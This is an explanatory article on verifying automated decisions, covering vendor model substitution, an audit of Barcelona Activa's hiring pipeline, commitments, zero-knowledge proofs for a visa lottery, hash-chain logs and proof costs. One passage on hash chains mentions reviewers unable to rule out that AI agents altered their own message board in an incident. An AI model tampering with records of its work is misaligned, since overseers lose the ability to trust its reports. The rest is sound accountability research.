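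Black-box results match a system's behaviour in practice only if the auditor queries the same system that makes the real decisions. A vendor could let auditors test one model on a separate server while the live service runs another. Cen and Alur say that the match is certain, although they list manipulation as a problem for future research.

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) warn in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that a company selling access to a model over the internet could save money by running a cheaper version than the customer paid for, and the customer might not notice. Substitution can also happen without any wish to deceive. *Accountable Algorithms* reports that many American jurisdictions have used updated voting software in place of the certified version because they were under pressure to fix bugs or add features.

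The auditors of the invented benefits agency re-ran stored cases through the approved model, a check that can reveal whether the agency was using a different one. If the live model decides 2 per cent of cases differently, a random sample of 150 past decisions has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mismatch. The check works only if the agency stored the real inputs and decisions. It also covers only the software, and people may shape a decision before and after the software runs.

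### Seven stages of hiring in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, finds candidates for employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst chooses filters and search terms.
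4. Commercial software called TalentClue searches the candidate database.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and makes the final choice.

The shortlists were less equal by gender than the final hires. Women were 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that chance could explain.

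| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0 per cent of matched candidates but only 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce, did not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them or excluded them, or somebody may have removed their records while preparing the data.

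Galdón-Clavell, who works for the audit firm Eticas, argues that this system would have passed an ordinary audit of overall hiring rates. That depends on which stage the audit examines. In 2017 around 18 per cent of candidates were shortlisted, and the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points. The impact ratio would have been roughly 0.7, so a simple audit of the shortlists would have revealed the problem. By 2022 the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points, and a single audit in that year could have missed it.

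The data set also gives less certainty than its size suggests, because one person can appear in many pairings. Candidates recorded as non-binary or other were shortlisted in about 10 of 285 pairings (3.51 per cent). At the men's rate of 11.89 per cent, the number would have been about 34. If a few people account for most of the 285 pairings, the usual statistical tests make the gap look more certain than it is.

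The most useful finding may be how much evidence the agency lacked. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so. The agency also had no record of the search terms, the people the search left out, or the analysts' reasons for choosing a shortlist. Employers did not systematically report what happened to shortlisted candidates, so even the reassuring figure for people hired may be incomplete. The data contained no qualifications or work experience, and the vendor did not disclose how its software matched and ranked people.

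As a result, the audit could not separate the effects of the software, the analysts and the pool of candidates. Black-box tests of TalentClue could have isolated the software's effect, and a log of filters and search terms would have helped isolate the effect of the analysts.

### Why published source code does not settle the matter

*Accountable Algorithms* argues that publishing source code, which a city in Barcelona's position might demand of its vendor, is neither sufficient nor necessary to show that an agency followed its rules.

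Publishing a system's source code is not sufficient because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. With machine learning, the code may show only how the developers trained a model, while the rule that decides cases is in the learned values. Some systems also change so often that the published version is out of date before anyone has analysed it. And publication does not prove that the agency used the published code in a particular case.

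Publishing a system's code and data can also do harm. Tax cheats could use the code that selects returns for audit to avoid detection, and checking individual decisions would require disclosing the private data behind them. Publication is unnecessary because an agency can prove, without revealing a rule, that it fixed the rule in advance and applied it to everyone. The article demonstrates this with an American visa lottery.

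### A lottery that applicants can check

When the article appeared in 2017, the US State Department ran a yearly lottery for 50,000 permanent-resident visas. It grouped applicants by region, put each group in random order and selected people from the top of each list. In the 2012 lottery, the department announced wrong results because of programming errors. Some applicants suspected that officials favoured people who helped the US government, and this suspicion could put winners in danger at home.

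Publishing the code would not have resolved these suspicions, because the software took its random numbers from the operating system and a second run would have produced different winners. Publishing the applications would have exposed people who did not want anyone to know they had applied.

The proposed remedy starts with a cryptographic commitment. The department combines a file with a long random number, called the opening key, and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes the string and keeps the file and the key. Balan and colleagues write that a commitment must be hiding, meaning the string reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning nobody can later produce a different file and key that match the string. The key is necessary because some secrets are easy to guess. If an agency published only the hash of a fraud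 score between 0 and 100, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

The department would then run the lottery in this order:

1. Before applications open, it publishes a commitment to its software.
2. When applications close, it publishes a commitment to all of them.
3. It fixes a seed, which is a number from which the software calculates all its random choices.
4. It runs the software and announces the winners.
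5. It publishes a proof that the committed software, applied to the committed applications and the seed, produced those winners.

For example, suppose there are five applications for two visas. The software multiplies each application number by the seed, divides the result by 101 and keeps the remainder. The applications with the two lowest remainders get the visas.

| Application number | Remainder with seed 37 | Remainder with seed 38 |
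|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 52 |
| 25 | 16 (wins) | 41 (wins) |
| 48 | 59 | 6 (wins) |
| 63 | 8 (wins) | 71 |
| 90 | 98 | 87 |

Anyone who knows the seed can repeat the draw and get the same winners. But an official who could choose the seed could make application 48 win. Even an official who could only rerun the draw could do so secretly until a chosen friend won. If one applicant in twenty wins, 100 runs give a 99 per cent chance that the friend wins at least once.

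So nobody should control the seed alone. The department could combine a number from a public dice roll, a number from an independent charity and a secret number that the department committed to before applications opened. If at least one of these numbers is random and nobody can change theirs after seeing the others, the seed is random too. Physical draws also need checking, since the 1969 US military draft lottery turned out to favour some months of birth over others.

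The last step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a woman claims that they are different colours. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would have less than a one in a million chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, he can therefore be confident that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is which colour.

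For software, the prover rewrites the calculation as a series of additions and multiplications and encodes every intermediate result in a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 7. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so checking a few random points will almost certainly expose a false step. In the visa lottery, anyone can use these random checks to confirm the winners without seeing the software or the applications.

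With commitments alone, a dishonest department could commit to a meaningless file, or refuse to open the commitment when a court asked. The court could then assume the worst about the missing file, but it would not know what the department had done. A valid proof shows from the start that the commitments contain working software and usable applications. If somebody later challenges the lottery, a court can order the department to open the commitments and can compare the code with the statute.

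The department could still add fake applications and give a winning place to whomever it liked. *Accountable Algorithms* acknowledges that it is difficult to prove there are no fake applications and points to methods from electronic voting. Real applicants can at least check that the department included their applications. If it arranges the hashes of ten million applications in a tree, each applicant needs only about 24 hashes to confirm that her application is in the tree.

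### Logs that show later changes

A hash chain applies the same idea to a growing log. The agency hashes each new record together with the previous hash, so each hash depends on every record up to that point.

Suppose a log computes each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the new record and keeping the last three digits. It starts from 0 and records fraud scores of 78, 64 and 91, so the hashes are 78, 610 and 361. If somebody later changes the first score to 74, the hashes become 74, 582 and 165. An auditor who wrote down 361 at the time will see that the log has changed. Many other sets of scores would also give 361 here, but with a real hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute.

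The agency must regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside its control. Otherwise, it could change an old record and recalculate every later hash. The reviewers of the Hugging Face incident could not rule out that OpenAI's agents had altered their message board before OpenAI copied it. If an outside party had received a hash every hour, the reviewers might have been able to check whether anyone had changed older messages.

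A hash chain does not stop anyone from recording false information. If an investigator opens a file for 40 seconds and records that she spent ten minutes on it, the chain preserves the false entry. The agency can also leave a case out of the log. Giving claimants numbered receipts would make omissions easier to find.

### What researchers have built

Proofs for small models are now practical. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) reports how long it took to prove single decisions on an Apple workstation with 48 gigabytes of memory.

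| Model | Learned values | Time to prove one decision | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income classifier | 110 | 0.6 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| Credit-risk model | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Image classifier in five sizes | 415,000 to 3.5 million | 7.7 to 7.9 seconds | Not given |

The income classifier normally makes a decision in about five millionths of a second, so the proof takes more than 100,000 times as long. That could still be practical for a benefits agency. If the invented agency's fraud model were the size of the credit-risk model, one such workstation could prove a year's 40,000 decisions in about eight hours.

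The image results need independent repetition because Scaramuzza and colleagues ran each version only once. The largest version does about 30 times as much arithmetic as the smallest, yet took no longer to prove. They attribute this to their software, which padded all five calculations to the same size. The constant time is therefore weak evidence of how much longer a much larger model would take.

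An agency can save computing time by proving only a random share of its decisions and putting the rest in a hash chain for spot checks. For the income classifier, proving one decision in ten cut the average time per decision to 59 milliseconds, and proving one in a hundred cut it to 6 milliseconds. Sampling detects widespread cheating better than individual favours. If an auditor demands proofs for 400 randomly chosen decisions out of 40,000, after the agency can no longer change the log, and the agency broke its own policy in 400 cases, the sample has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the agency broke the policy for only ten people, the chance is about 10 per cent.

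Decisions made by large language models are much harder to prove. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers that proofs for models with tens of billions of learned values take too much computation for routine use. He proposes running such a model inside a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement identifying the software loaded there. For each grant application, the system would produce a signed record that links the original document, the version the model read, the model, the scoring rules and the result. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare their own system with earlier ones of this kind, which made image models at most about twice as slow. But auditors have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could undermine secrecy and accuracy.

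Researchers have also tried methods that split the work between several computers. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite one, Priveri, that needed 22 seconds to produce one word or word fragment from a model with seven billion parameters. It catches cheating only with some probability, and its secrecy depends on the computers' operators not colluding. In 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no system that could prove the whole chain from the original data through training to a decision.

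Even a sound proof may not apply to the service that people use. A bank could prove to an auditor that its approved model scored a set of test cases correctly, then use a different model for real customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. The visa protocol closes this gap for announced results because its proof covers the actual winners. A bank could close it by giving each customer a proof along with the decision, or by adding every real decision to a hash chain tied to the approved model.

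Rounding creates a smaller gap, because proof systems usually work with a rounded copy of a model, and the error can reach one part in a thousand. With a cut-off of 75, a household scoring within about 0.08 of it could get a different decision from the rounded copy than from the original. The agency can avoid this by using the rounded copy for its real decisions too.

### Valid proofs of bad decisions

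A zero-knowledge proof shows that an agency followed its stated policy, but the policy itself may be unlawful. Australia's benefits agency could have committed to Robodebt's averaging formula and the correct annual incomes, then proved that every debt followed from them. The proofs would all have been valid even though the debts had no legal basis.

The data may also be wrong. Suppose an employer and the tax office both report the same $1,240 in wages to the invented agency, and its fraud software counts them twice. A cryptographic proof could show that the software added the two figures correctly. Digital signatures from both sources could show that nobody changed the figures in transit, but not whether both figures referred to the same wages.

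Developers can prove some exact claims about fairness, for example that changing an applicant's recorded sex would not change their credit score. A model with this property may still reject most part-time workers, many of them women. A developer could also prove that an impact ratio was above 0.8 without revealing any applicant's data, but small groups and missing information would make that ratio as unreliable as in an ordinary audit. Courts still have to rule on vague legal standards such as "reasonable suspicion".

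Proofs also cover only the steps a computer carries out. Even if TalentClue's vendor proved that its software had applied every filter correctly, Barcelona Activa would still not know why an analyst had excluded candidates by age, or whether the employer had requested it.
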